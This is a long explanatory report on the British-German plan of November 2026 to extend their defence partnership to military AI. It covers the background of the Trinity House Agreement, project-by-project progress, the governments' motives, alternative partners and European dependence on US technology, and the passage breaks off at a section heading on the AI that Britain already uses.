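# The British-German plan to develop military AI together (November 2026)

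## What did Britain and Germany agree on 2 November 2026?

On 2 November 2026 the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, met in Berlin and agreed to extend their countries' defence partnership to artificial intelligence. The two governments want to research, test and use AI together in their armed forces. Their partnership dates from the Trinity House Agreement, which they signed in London in October 2024, and its earlier joint projects cover areas such as long-range missiles, drones and cyber defence. AI is the vaguest addition so far, since the ministers named no system or sum of money and the plan's only date is for a meeting in 2027.

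### What "military AI" can mean

Military AI is software that learns from data or reasons over it and that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to weapons. This includes routine tools. For example, a program might use an army's lorry repair records to predict which gearboxes will fail next month, so that spare parts arrive in time. A wrong prediction could leave a lorry idle while it waits for parts.

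A decision-support system sorts information or proposes actions, such as possible targets, and leaves the decision to a person. For example, software might search hours of drone video for shapes that look like tanks, mark them on a map and rank them for an officer, who then decides whether to fire. The officer can check a proposal properly with ten minutes and the original video, but usually can't with ten seconds and forty more proposals waiting. In that case, the human decision is close to a formality.

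Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action. A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. It is an autonomous weapon if its software picks the target alone, but not if an operator has to confirm each strike. The only difference can be a software setting that nobody outside the unit can see.

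Streeting and Pistorius announced cooperation on AI for their armed forces. That description fits the lorry program, the video software and the drone equally well, so it is unclear whether the plan has anything to do with targets. In *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026), an essay in the German political monthly *Blätter*, Leon Oelschläger argues that armed forces increasingly hand decisions about targets to technology, while hardly anyone discusses the resulting ethical and legal questions.

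### From a newspaper article to a joint statement

The news came out before the ministers met. Streeting had written an article for that Monday's *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a large German daily, and the German news agency dpa reported on it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, relayed the dpa report in Chinese as *英德两国拟将人工智能纳入军事合作* (高, 2026). In Xinhua's version, Streeting presents AI as one more field of cooperation after cyber defence, which the two countries had added in 2025. He wrote that joint work on AI would help deepen the defence relationship, and he expected representatives of both governments and of companies to hold talks in early 2027 to advance the plan.

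Other outlets reported the story the same day. The agency's financial service, dpa-AFX, reported in *London und Berlin wollen Militär-Zusammenarbeit auf KI ausweiten* (2026) that both ministers wanted to extend military cooperation to AI. Another German report, *Deutschland und Großbritannien bauen KI-Forschung beim Militär aus* (2026), drew on Streeting's article and said the partnership would add joint AI research and development. The European broadcaster Euronews published its English version, *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI in 2027* (2026), online at 14:23 Berlin time.

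That afternoon Streeting and Pistorius held the German-British Defence Ministerial Council and a joint press conference. According to Xinhua's *Germany, Britain pledge to enhance defence ties* (2026), Pistorius said that relations were at an all-time high and that the two countries were turning plans into action. He cited the joint missile with a range of more than 2,000 km and joint purchases of missiles, artillery and bridging systems. Streeting spoke of a threat unprecedented since the end of the Cold War and called for closer work between the two defence industries.

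That Xinhua story mentions AI only in connection with Streeting's newspaper article, not in anything either minister said in Berlin. This is weak evidence that nobody raised it, since a short agency report leaves out a great deal. But the German press didn't treat AI as the main business of the day either. The defence news site hartpunkt led its evening report, *Pistorius kündigt weitere gemeinsame Rüstungsprojekte mit Großbritannien an* (2026), with further joint arms projects. The public radio station Deutschlandfunk used a general headline, *Deutschland und Großbritannien stärken militärische Zusammenarbeit* (2026). On a German public-information portal, *Germany and UK expand defence cooperation* (2026) opens with precision weapons, Eurofighter missiles and a space project, and mentions AI in half a sentence further down.

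The joint statement that the ministers issued after the meeting contains their only identifiable decision on AI. Xinhua's Berlin correspondents 张 and 李 (2026) reported in *德英将深化人工智能等领域防务合作* that the ministers had decided to extend the cyber lighthouse project to AI and to strengthen cooperation on research and development, trials and application of the technology. A lighthouse project is a flagship project under the Trinity House Agreement. The cyber project, which the UK government announced in October 2025, is meant to let the two countries' cyber forces share data, intelligence and tools securely.

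The tie between AI and the cyber project rests on two Chinese accounts. The second, China Military Online's *Germany, UK accelerate defense cooperation in emerging domains* (2026), by Jia Zhenzhen and Zheng Siqing of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, describes the same extension. Chinese state media are not neutral observers of two NATO members, and the later account may well draw on the earlier one. But both fit what German outlets reported about the missile and about space, and Streeting had mentioned AI alongside cyber defence in his article, so there is little reason to doubt the substance.

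The exact wording of the November statement and of Streeting's article is less reliable, because the first comes from Xinhua's Chinese text and the second from news agencies. The ministers' statement of May 2025, the UK-Germany Defence Ministerial Council's *Joint Statement on Trinity House Progress*, is on the German defence ministry's website in English. Any argument based on a single verb in the later texts may depend on a translator's choice.

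### Three verbs and a date

With that warning, the wordings do differ.

| Where the wording comes from | What the two countries would do |
|---|---|
| Streeting's article, as Xinhua reported it in English | "test, develop, and deploy AI technologies in their armed forces" |
| Streeting's article, as 高 relayed it from dpa | test and develop the technology jointly, and bring it into the forces step by step |
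| Streeting's article, in *Deutschland und Großbritannien bauen KI-Forschung beim Militär aus* | add joint AI research and development to the partnership |
| Headline by Euronews | "jointly develop military AI in 2027" |
| Joint statement, as 张 and 李 reported it | strengthen cooperation on research and development, trials and application |

The difference between "deploy" in the article and "application" in the statement is probably insignificant. The Chinese word that Xinhua's correspondents used can mean either, and the English original may have "use", "deploy" or another word.

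The headline's "jointly develop" departs further from the statement, which, as Xinhua reported it, says only that the two countries will "strengthen cooperation". Britain and Germany could do that by each writing their own software, testing it at the same exercise and swapping the results. They could also build a common product, as the headline suggests and as they are already doing with a missile. Nothing published so far indicates which they will do.

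The timing partly explains this. Euronews published at 14:23, and the ministers were only due to meet that afternoon, so the headline almost certainly reflects Streeting's article rather than the statement both governments issued afterwards. Where the article and the statement differ, the statement is the better guide to what was agreed, because it carries both names and the article was one minister's account for a newspaper audience.

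The statement mentions developing before testing, but the English report of Streeting's article puts "test" first. If the forces do test first, they would presumably start with software that is already on sale, though this is a guess from word order.

Government and industry figures will meet "next spring to shape the plan", according to the summary under the English headline, and nobody has named specific systems or budgets. The headline's "in 2027" caused more confusion than its verb because it suggests that work on a system, or even the system itself, is due that year. Euronews' German edition, *UK und Deutschland planen gemeinsame Militär-KI ab 2027* (2026), similarly dates joint military AI from 2027 ("ab 2027"). Judging by its web address, the Hungarian edition was the most accurate, saying that the two countries would hold talks in 2027 about joint military AI.

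Officials and companies are to meet in 2027. One report, following dpa, gives the date as early 2027, while Euronews gives spring in both its English and German versions. These may be two translations of the same phrase, since the German *Frühjahr* can include the end of winter, and a meeting in March would fit both. The sources don't support a date more precise than the first half of 2027.

The German summary also says that the participants are to work out (*ausarbeiten*) the plan at that meeting, which suggests that there was no detailed plan in November. Companies would be present while the governments write it, so they could influence its contents before any public document sets out what the armed forces need.

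### What the ministers left open

The reports of the article and of the statement include no budget, lead body, legal text or named system for the AI work, and no timetable beyond the 2027 meeting.

The most important omission is the type of system, because almost everything else depends on it. A tool for predicting repairs and a tool for proposing targets need different data and different tests, and they raise different legal questions. The rest of the joint statement offers a few hints at best. Under air force cooperation, 张 and 李 list drones and the ability to fight in coordinated teams, which normally means crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. Such teams need a good deal of AI, but the AI passage belongs to the cyber project, so it would be wrong to assume that it refers to them. Still, AI could become part of the partnership through several areas of cooperation, only one of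 which is labelled as involving AI.

The cyber project belongs to Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command and Germany's Cyber and Information Domain Service, as the UK government set out in 2025. Because AI has been placed in that project, these two organisations are the natural candidates to run the AI work. Neither government has publicly given them the task, however, and a research agency or procurement office could just as well take the lead once the work moves beyond networks and data.

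No one has said what the work would cost or how the two countries would split the cost. If the extension involves only meetings and small trials at first, the cyber project's existing funding might cover it for a while. Building and fielding a common system would need a budget line in each country.

The ministers agreed on AI in a passage of a joint statement. A statement of this sort is normally a political commitment that neither side can enforce in court. At the same meeting, the officials in charge of armaments on both sides signed a cooperation agreement on procuring the Sting Ray, a British lightweight torpedo. Unlike the AI passage, that agreement is a signed document covering a named product.

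Britain has set out AI partnerships more fully with other countries. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, issued by the British prime minister and the Ukrainian president in August 2026, is devoted to an AI partnership and mentions the use of AI in defence near the top. The German arrangement looks slight by comparison, but it has the practical advantage of building on a project in which the two countries' cyber forces were already supposed to be working together, so they don't have to create a new structure.

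### The rest of the meeting, and what has followed

Most of the day's other results were more concrete. Besides the torpedo agreement, the two countries plan to buy missiles for the Eurofighter combat aircraft together. They agreed on a new key project for space surveillance and earth observation, and 张 and 李 add satellite communications to the fields that the ministers want to explore. According to *Germany and UK expand defence cooperation*, London also signalled that it was open to German involvement in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the fighter aircraft that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan. All three partners have to agree, and Pistorius planned to speak to Italy and Japan within two weeks. He and Streeting were also due to chair the Ukraine Defence Contact Group, which coordinates military aid to Ukraine, together for the first time on 17 November.

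Ten days after the Berlin agreement, Britain reached another AI agreement with Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers defence, computing power, AI security and international governance. It has no visible connection to the German plan. Britain therefore made at least three commitments on AI and defence between August and mid-November, each with a different partner. It is not known whether these will contribute to one another or compete for the same specialists.

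The British-German plan had changed little by the end of the month. On 27 November, Jia and Zheng wrote in China Military Online that the arrangements were still at "the stage of directional consensus", meaning that the two sides agree on their goals but have yet to work out how to reach them. They predict that the two forces will eventually share data in real time over secure cloud networks, but doubt whether Britain and Germany can agree on common testing standards.

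## What is the Trinity House Agreement, and what has it delivered so far?

The Trinity House Agreement is a pact between the British and German defence ministries. John Healey, then the British defence secretary, and his German counterpart, Boris Pistorius, signed it on 23 October 2024. In *Germany, UK to sign pact on long-range weapons, sweeping defense ties* (2024), Sprenger called it a reboot of relations that had lacked structure since Britain left the European Union.

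The UK Ministry of Defence's *Agreement on Defence co-operation* (2024) sets five aims for the two ministries. They want to strengthen security in Europe and the North Atlantic; support their defence industries and develop equipment together; back each other in NATO and the United Nations; and coordinate long-term military aid to partners. The fifth aim is better interoperability, which is the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to exchange data and work together. The ministries will share costs and benefits "equitably" across their cooperation as a whole, so in principle one side could pay more for a missile and less for something else.

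Under Section 10, the agreement is not a treaty and creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Either ministry can leave at any time, though it should give 90 days' notice. The lack of legal force hardly matters for everyday cooperation, since no court would order an air force to share its aircraft. It matters more for expensive projects, because a company can't treat a ministerial promise as a purchase order.

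### Who runs the agreement, and what makes a lighthouse project

The two defence ministers and their senior staff form the Defence Ministerial Council, which decides by consensus, so either minister can block a proposal. Three bodies report to it. The Military Steering Committee deals with the armed forces, including their doctrine. The Ministerial Group on Equipment and Capability Co-operation, or MECC, handles equipment and industry. Officials discuss wider policy in the Defence Policy Dialogue, which has a sub-group on nuclear issues. The council can pick new areas for cooperation, so Streeting and Pistorius could add AI in November 2026 without amending the agreement.

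Lighthouse projects don't appear in the agreement. The ministers announced the first four in a separate communiqué, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-Germany Trinity House Agreement on Defence*. These projects cover long-range missiles, drones and data links between aircraft, land forces on NATO's eastern flank, and the seas of northern Europe. Three months earlier, the ministries had already called a joint engineer battalion one of their existing "lighthouses" in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Declaration on Enhanced Defence Cooperation between Germany and the United Kingdom* (2024).

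Each of the four projects came with a list of short-term and medium-term tasks, but no deadlines or budgets. The ministers also did not define what qualifies as a lighthouse project or say when they would close one. In practice, ministers announce a project, officers and officials work out what it involves, and the council reviews progress at its next meeting. To commit to something specific, the two sides can sign a further written arrangement, and any purchase then follows national contract law.

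The council first met on 15 May 2025, and the equipment group met in Berlin in March 2026 and in London that October. Their reviews are not very demanding, at least in public. The ministers' May 2025 statement listed steps the two sides had taken but did not go through the 2024 tasks one by one, so a task that had made no progress could go unmentioned.

### What the Kensington Treaty adds

Since October 2026, the partnership has also come under a broader treaty. Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, and German chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the Kensington Treaty in London on 17 July 2025. Its text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2026), covers subjects from migration to rail links. Under Article 30, the treaty takes effect on the day the two governments exchange their ratification documents.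 Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, and Merz exchanged them in Berlin on 8 October 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint UK-Germany Statement* (2026). The AI announcement followed less than four weeks later.

Article 3 of the treaty contains the main defence commitment, which requires each country to assist the other, including by military means, if it comes under armed attack. They had already promised each other help as NATO members, so this probably changes more politically than militarily. Most of the industrial and technical commitments are weaker. For example, the governments "shall seek" to support their defence industries. Article 23 requires them to continue existing agreements between ministries within the framework of the treaty. This gives the Trinity House Agreement as a whole some protection, but it doesn't seem to make any single project a legal duty, so the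 governments could cancel a torpedo or missile project without breaching Article 23.

The treaty's timetable may be more useful than its legal force. The heads of government have to meet every two years and endorse a list of projects. The German Federal Government's *Friendship and Bilateral Cooperation Treaty* gives the first list, on which Trinity House is the second of 17 projects. The next meeting is due in early 2027, around when officials and companies are supposed to discuss the AI plan. Nobody has announced a connection between the two, but if the heads of government put military AI on their next list, they would have to come back to it two years later.

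The treaty itself provides no basis for joint military AI. It mentions AI twice, once as a tool that hostile states might misuse and once as a field of research and technology, and neither mention is in the defence chapter.

### The AI promise of 2024

AI was part of Trinity House from the start. The October 2024 communiqué's medium-term tasks for land forces included "Joint development of military doctrines for future land warfighting, supported by Artificial Intelligence" and other new technologies. Doctrine is the set of principles an army teaches its officers about how to fight, such as how to combine tanks with artillery. The ministers also wanted to explore AI-supported undersea surveillance to help protect cables and pipelines.

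The sentence about doctrine could mean that the armies will write doctrine for soldiers who fight with the help of AI, or that they will use AI to write the doctrine, for instance by running thousands of simulated battles. The first is more likely because the communiqué is about the future of land warfare.

It is unclear what became of the promise. In May 2025 the UK-Germany Defence Ministerial Council reported that the two armies had signed a joint vision statement, but the council did not mention AI or doctrine for land warfare. The July 2025 project list does not include the promise either. Its omission from the list is a little more telling, because the 2024 communiqué had only two medium-term tasks for land forces, and the list includes the other one, common uncrewed systems to accompany future ground vehicles.

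The ministers had made a promise on AI but didn't report on it publicly in either of the 2025 documents. That doesn't mean the armies gave up. The ministers had set no date, nine months is not long for a medium-term task, and the vision statement may well deal with doctrine. Any work on it would also belong to the Military Steering Committee, and a draft manual is less likely than a missile to be announced in a press release. The November 2026 plan could also go without a public progress report if nobody sets a deadline for it.

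### The record, project by project

The other projects are better documented. The table separates what the ministers first promised from what the two sides later signed, paid for or used.

| Project | First promised | Signed since | Contract or money | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Precision Strike missiles | October 2024 | No contract announced at the March 2026 talks | No programme budget announced at those talks | Planned for the 2030s |
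| Sting Ray torpedo | October 2024 | Agreements in May 2025 and November 2026 | No purchase contract confirmed | Still in development in May 2025 |
| Joint maritime patrols | October 2024 | Not needed for the first flights | Used existing British aircraft | German crews flying by May 2025 |
| Boxer, including RCH 155 artillery | October 2024 for Boxer, July 2025 for RCH 155 | Joint contract in December 2025 | £52 million for three test vehicles | British guns planned by the end of the decade |
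| Military bridges | May 2025 | Statement of intent in May 2025 | Through an existing British contract | Unclear |
| Drones and air force data links | October 2024 | "Flight Plan" by May 2025 | None named | Unclear |

Deep Precision Strike, the joint long-range missile programme, is the largest of these and the furthest from completion. In 2024 the ministers promised to compare their needs and then develop something together. In May 2025 they confirmed the range of over 2,000 km and placed the work within the European Long Range Strike Approach, a group of European missile projects. Molinelli (2025) writes in *The “new” defence agreements between UK and Germany* that there could be as many as 13 such projects, led by different countries. In July 2025 the two governments said they aimed to deliver a capability "within a decade".

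In March 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK and Germany meet to advance deep precision strike missile programme* described the design more clearly, as a family of stealthy cruise missiles, which are hard for radar to detect, and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Ground-launched versions come first, and the two countries will also look into air and naval versions. The announcement includes a figure of £270 billion for British defence over the whole parliament, but none for the missile. According to 张 and 李, the ministers spoke of significant progress in their November 2026 statement. Pistorius made a narrower claim to reporters that day, saying that consultations with industry were progressing, according to Xinhua. After two years, the governments have a range, a rough design and a decade for delivery, but are still in talks with manufacturers.

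The Sting Ray torpedo, which aircraft drop to attack submarines, shows how many agreements can precede a purchase. In October 2024 the ministers said they would promote buying the new version together. In May 2025 they signed an agreement "driving forward" a joint procurement, and a cooperation agreement followed in November 2026. Each step may have settled details such as quantities or shares of the cost, but the descriptions of the two agreements are so similar that an outsider can't tell how far the second goes beyond the first. There is no sign so far that the November agreement is an order for torpedoes.

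Cooperation on patrol aircraft went much faster. Both countries have bought the P-8A Poseidon, an American aircraft that hunts submarines, and Britain bases its fleet at Lossiemouth in Scotland. By May 2025 German crews had flown on British P-8As twice, in support of a NATO operation in the Baltic, and had begun to prepare for the arrival of their own aircraft. In October 2025 Healey and Pistorius visited Lossiemouth for the agreement's first anniversary and announced the cyber lighthouse project there. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Landmark UK-Germany defence agreement to strengthen our security and prosperity* had also promised that German aircraft would operate from Scotland, but this is harder to confirm because the later accounts are about German crews.

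On land, the clearest result is a contract for the RCH 155, a large gun on the Boxer armoured vehicle that both armies use. Britain's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment & Support, announced the contract in *UK and Germany sign £52m contract for cutting-edge artillery*. Euronews (2025) covered the purchase that December. The contract buys only test vehicles, one for Britain and two for Germany, and the two countries will share the trials. The defence publisher Janes reported that Britain wants a minimum number of deployable RCH 155s by the end of the decade.

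Under a May 2025 statement of intent between the two armies, Germany can buy British-pattern bridges through a contract Britain already had, without a new competition. It is unclear whether Germany has since placed an order, although Pistorius counts bridging among the joint purchases.

The drone project is the hardest to judge. The 2024 tasks were quite specific and included fitting common missiles to both countries' drones. By May 2025 the air forces had written a "Flight Plan" for connecting their systems, and in November 2026 the ministers again promised to work on drones. Such planning can be useful, but outsiders can check little of it.

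### Does the partnership deliver, or mostly announce?

In *Britain and Germany review joint strike programme* (2026), an article for the UK Defence Journal, Langford argues that Trinity House has led to more concrete activity than most bilateral defence agreements do in two years. He cites the German crews at Lossiemouth, joint work on uncrewed systems and the German arms maker Rheinmetall's expansion in Britain, including a planned gun barrel factory. The equipment group's regular meetings also support his view. It met twice in 2026, and both countries' armaments chiefs attended in October, which suggests that the partnership has become part of officials' routine.

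Sceptics also have good arguments. Analysts at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, PISM (2024), noted at the outset that the agreement was narrower than Britain's Lancaster House Treaty with France and not legally binding. They thought Germany's real involvement would depend on political will and money. Sceptics also argue that the ministers partly relabelled existing work. In *Trinity House Agreement opens new cooperation paths for UK and Germany* (2024), Molinelli pointed out that Boxer, the training of German helicopter pilots in Britain and a joint purchase of all-terrain vehicles all began under the previous British government.

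Molinelli's point weakens the Boxer example most, since the two armies would probably have tested the same gun together without any agreement. It affects the patrol flights less, because they followed a specific promise within seven months. In general, the partnership has delivered where one side already had what was needed, such as an aircraft with spare seats or a contract with room for another buyer. It has mostly produced announcements where something still has to be developed. This is no great failing in the case of the missile, since such a weapon takes many years and a contract in the first two would have been surprising.

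### How long from announcement to contract?

Only the RCH 155 project can be timed from the October 2024 communiqué to a contract. The contract for its test vehicles came about 14 months later, but this makes the process look faster than it is, because Boxer cooperation was already under way and the contract was small. Sting Ray has gone more than 24 months without a confirmed purchase, and the missile has taken just as long to reach consultations with industry. Bridging can't be timed without the date of an order.

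A fair estimate is therefore a little over a year for an existing product and more than two years for anything still in development. This estimate is based on one finished case and two unfinished ones, so the true range could be much wider.

Counting from 2 November 2026, a joint AI contract would come around the start of 2028 by the first figure and after November 2028 by the second. The forces could buy software faster than guns, especially if they only buy a few licences for a trial. The purchase could also take longer, since the RCH 155 buyers already knew which gun they wanted.

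## Why did the two governments add AI, and why with each other?

The British and German governments have given many reasons for closer defence ties but very few for including AI. One reason, which 高 relayed from Streeting's article, is to deepen the defence relationship, but that would justify cooperating on almost anything. Any fuller explanation has to draw on what ministers said about defence in general and on outside analysts.

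### What the ministers said

Russia comes up in nearly every statement. Ten days after the Berlin meeting, Streeting (2026), in *Defence Secretary Wes Streeting speech at Atlantic Future Forum*, called the war in Ukraine "a wake-up call for European security" and said that Russian activity in Britain's maritime area had risen by 41% during the year. The heads of the two armed forces had made a similar case together in February, arguing that "rearmament is not warmongering" (Burke, 2026, *German and UK military chiefs state case for rearming*).

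Pistorius gave a more specific reason, but for the long-range missile rather than AI. He told reporters that NATO needs to be able to operate at greater distances, according to Xinhua. *Germany and UK expand defence cooperation* also quotes him describing Germany and Britain as "leading nations within the alliance".

These reasons would equally justify buying more artillery shells. The argument for AI in particular comes mainly from the war in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can steer itself over the last few hundred metres is then more likely to hit its target. In the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*, Streeting said that Ukraine was "pushing the frontier of defence innovation". He was announcing work with Kyiv, though, so it is an inference that the same lesson led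 him to work with Germany.

A shortage of soldiers may be a second reason for Germany. A paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Chancellor Merz's party, recommends AI partly because it could take work off scarce military staff (*Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*).

The clearest high-level support for joint work on AI came in June 2026 from the E5, a group made up of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom that meets to discuss European defence. In the UK Government's *E5 Leaders’ Statement* (2026), the leaders promised closer cooperation between their defence industries, with a focus on air defence, uncrewed systems, AI and long-range firepower. They wanted NATO to get new equipment "at the necessary speed, scale and value".

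Four months later, a week before the Berlin meeting, the five defence ministers did not mention AI in their *E5 Defence Ministers' Statement* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). They wrote about the Russian threat, Europe's responsibility for its own security and the need for common equipment requirements. The omission probably means little, since they didn't discuss any individual technologies.

Ministers are open about the commercial motive. In the UK Government's *New 2000 km deep precision strike weapon to be developed*, Healey said that the partnership was helping to make defence "an engine for growth". The UK Government says the two sides have also promised to promote defence exports together. In October 2026 Burnham and Merz added an "Industrial Tech Corridor", which the Prime Minister's Office described as a way to connect young AI companies with industrial customers. The corridor isn't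 a defence scheme, but some of the companies involved could well attend the military AI talks in 2027.

### Why Britain and Germany chose each other

Desmarais (2026), in *Europe’s AI defence revolution*, reported that analysts saw Germany, France, Ukraine and the United Kingdom as the countries that had done most to bring AI into their armed forces. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, each government had only three advanced partners to choose from in Europe.

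The best-argued case for pairing Britain with Germany was published a year before the AI plan. In Chatham House's *The UK and Germany should combine their strengths to address weaknesses* (2025), one of the people who wrote Britain's 2025 defence review argued that Britain had modern ideas but could hardly afford them, while Germany had plenty of money but outdated plans for what to buy. Germany expected to spend 3.5% of GDP on defence by 2029, and Britain by 2035. The paper proposed combining "UK thinking with German spending power".

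AI fits this argument quite well, because the author mainly complained that the German list did too little to create a digital force with a changing mix of crewed and autonomous equipment. But the author also helped write the British review, so is not a neutral judge of British thinking. The article also gives a reason for doubt, since 160 of the 178 items on the list that already had a contractor were going to German firms. If Berlin buys software in the same way, British companies may supply ideas but get few orders.

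Britain's wish to rebuild ties with Europe after Brexit is easier to document. Less than two months after Labour won the 2024 election, the Bundesregierung's *Joint declaration on deepening and enhancing UK-Germany relations* (2024) announced work on a treaty to reflect the two countries' "status as the closest of partners in Europe". Ministers have since extended the relationship to many other fields. They also have a separate statement on the safety and security of advanced AI, for which the British minister Liz Kendall called the countries "natural partners on these questions", according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce. This motive explains why Britain wanted another project with Germany, but not why they chose AI, since space or quantum computing, which are also on the leaders' list, would have served the same purpose.

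Doubt about the United States is the motive analysts mention most readily, but it is also the hardest to prove. The Maritime Executive's *Mixed Messages for Maritime in the Refreshed UK Government* predicted that America First policies would gradually shift British defence spending towards British and European companies. That is a trade magazine's forecast, and it isn't specifically about AI. In October the E5 ministers called the United States "an indispensable Ally", but they would hardly have written anything else while they depend on American forces, so the phrase doesn't settle whether they have doubts.

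Jia and Zheng, the two Chinese military academics, argue more bluntly in China Military Online that America's changing priorities have made its commitments to Europe less certain. They also argue that the war in Ukraine exposed European weaknesses in new technology. In their view, Britain wants investment, shared costs, more secure supply chains and continued influence in Europe, while Germany wants to learn from Britain's arms industry and raise its own standing.

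This is the view of a rival power's military, and Jia and Zheng cite no document or official for the motives they describe. Still, their account of Britain's interests overlaps a good deal with what the British government has said openly about growth and Europe. Their claim about American reliability deserves more caution, because Beijing gains most when readers believe that America's allies are losing faith in Washington.

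The two governments may also have added AI because ministers wanted something new to announce at their meeting. Streeting had been defence secretary for only a few months, and AI could easily be added to the cyber lighthouse project. No source confirms this, but it would explain why the governments made the announcement before they had a plan.

### What other partners could offer

Ukraine has data from a large, ongoing war, which neither Britain nor Germany can produce. Developers train a program to recognise tanks using thousands of labelled pictures, and pictures from an exercise in Lower Saxony don't show burnt-out vehicles, improvised armour or a Russian crew trying to hide. Britain has secured access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Britain and Ukraine also have a project that uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors, for example around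 military bases.

Burnham and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, set out three kinds of work in their AI declaration of August 2026, according to the UK government. The governments will develop models together, arrange secure access to data and computing power, and jointly check that systems work as they should. Companies will build tools for agreed military problems, and universities will study subjects such as autonomy and synthetic data (artificial examples for training AI). The governments plan to begin with pilots and propose further arrangements within a few months.

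The British-Ukrainian declaration is not legally binding, and The Next Web's *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities* found no figure for its funding, so it is no firmer than the German plan on either point. Germany's advantages as a partner are its budget, its place in NATO's command structure and the chance to test in peacetime. The two partnerships could also benefit each other. Burnham and Zelenskyy agreed that they could share the results with trusted allies if both sides consent, so a British-Ukrainian model could reach German forces, but only if Kyiv agrees.

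AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, lets Britain work with the American military on technologies including AI, which Germany can't offer. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced common algorithms for their P-8A patrol aircraft, to process data from the buoys that listen for submarines. Germany is buying the same aircraft but isn't in AUKUS, so Britain presumably couldn't share those algorithms without the other members' consent. A purely British-German program would avoid that problem, as long as it contained no American parts under export control.

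Working through the E5 would let five governments share the cost of developing the software, which is most of its total cost, and adopt one data format. But all five would have to agree on what they want, and they have announced no joint AI project. Britain and Germany can start sooner by themselves. If their work succeeds, they could invite the other three to join, much as they have left the missile programme open to others.

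EU schemes have the money that the bilateral plan lacks, but their terms suit Germany better than Britain. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament confirmed that Britain had failed to reach an agreement to take part in the first round of SAFE, the EU's loan scheme for arms purchases. British companies can still supply up to 35% of the content of a SAFE contract, but a product that the two countries built in equal shares would exceed that limit. In October the E5 ministers, including Germany's, asked for EU schemes to stay open to non-EU allies "under certain conditions".

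The second EU-UK summit took place on 20 November 2026, 18 days after the Berlin meeting, and the leaders agreed on a joint statement (Council of the EU, *Joint statement EU-United Kingdom summit, 20 November 2026*, 2026). Even a generous deal on defence funds would not replace the bilateral plan, because someone would still have to design the projects that EU money pays for.

France is Germany's obvious alternative to Britain as a partner. As EU members, both countries can use EU defence funds, and France has Mistral, one of the few European companies that make large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their best-known joint project, which also includes Spain, is the Future Combat Air System, a planned fighter that would fly with drones and exchange data through a "combat cloud". It would need far more AI than Britain and Germany have so far promised to develop together. But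 the French company Dassault and the Franco-German group Airbus have quarrelled for years over who should lead, and Germany's interest in the British-led fighter suggests that the German government wants other options. A small AI project with Britain carries much less risk of such a dispute, mostly because there is little to divide up yet.

### Would the plan reduce dependence on the United States?

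The two governments may hope to rely less on American suppliers, although none of the published accounts of the Berlin agreement gives this as an aim. Both armed forces already have contracts with American companies, and a supplier or the American government might one day withhold a service, raise its price or gain access to sensitive data.

The table compares what Europe would need with what Britain and Germany have announced together.

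| Part of the system | What Europe would have to build | Announced by Britain and Germany together |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained for military work, which European forces can inspect, change and retrain | Joint research and development, with no model named |
| Data | A protected store of military data, with agreed labels and access rules | Secure data sharing between cyber forces |
| Cloud | Data centres under European control, approved for secret material and large enough for training | Work on secure cloud networks in the cyber project |
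| Chips | Designs and factories for advanced AI chips | Nothing |

Britain and Germany could achieve what the first two rows describe. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung calls for a secure strategic pool of data, trustworthy national and European institutions, and AI models with specifically military training. The two countries could start on all of these with the people they have. A model that predicts lorry repairs is small enough to train on a few machines. Large language models cost far more to train from scratch, but armed forces can download one that its developer has released for general use and run it on their own computers. The developer can't switch off that copy, though it can stop providing new versions.

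Cloud services are a more urgent weakness. If a foreign supplier cuts off a cloud service, the software on it may stop the same day. Secure networks alone don't solve this, because even a very secure cloud in Germany can belong to an American company. Europe would need its own operators, with enough spare computing power to take over the work. The two governments haven't said they will pay for this.

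Chips are the hardest part, because the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Europe is strong in one step, because the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the factory that TSMC and its European partners are building in Dresden is meant for less advanced chips for cars and industrial machines. A full European supply chain would take many years and far more money than two defence ministries could spare for AI. An export ban on chips would also take longer to do harm, because those already in European data centres would keep working.

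Britain does have a small military chip project, to explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots, but its partner is Ukraine.

There is therefore little evidence at present that the plan reduces dependence on the United States. Joint work could reduce it for models and data if the two countries share results and buy from European developers. It would not reduce Europe's need for American troops, satellites and intelligence, the dependence that worries most defence ministers. If the forces begin by testing software already on sale, some of it will probably be American, so a successful trial could lead to another contract for an American company.

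## What AI do the British and German armed forces already use, and how well has it worked?

Britain and Germany have both made the most progress with AI that finds targets and guides attack drones. Britain is building a network that passes target information between units, while Germany is buying loitering munitions and a surveillance system for its new brigade in Lithuania. Both armies have tried the HX-2, a loitering munition from the German company Helsing. By most accounts it has hit nearly every target in peacetime trials, but it has had more trouble in Ukraine. Far less is public about AI in cyber defence, although the two ministers attached their joint AI work to a cyber project.

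### Britain

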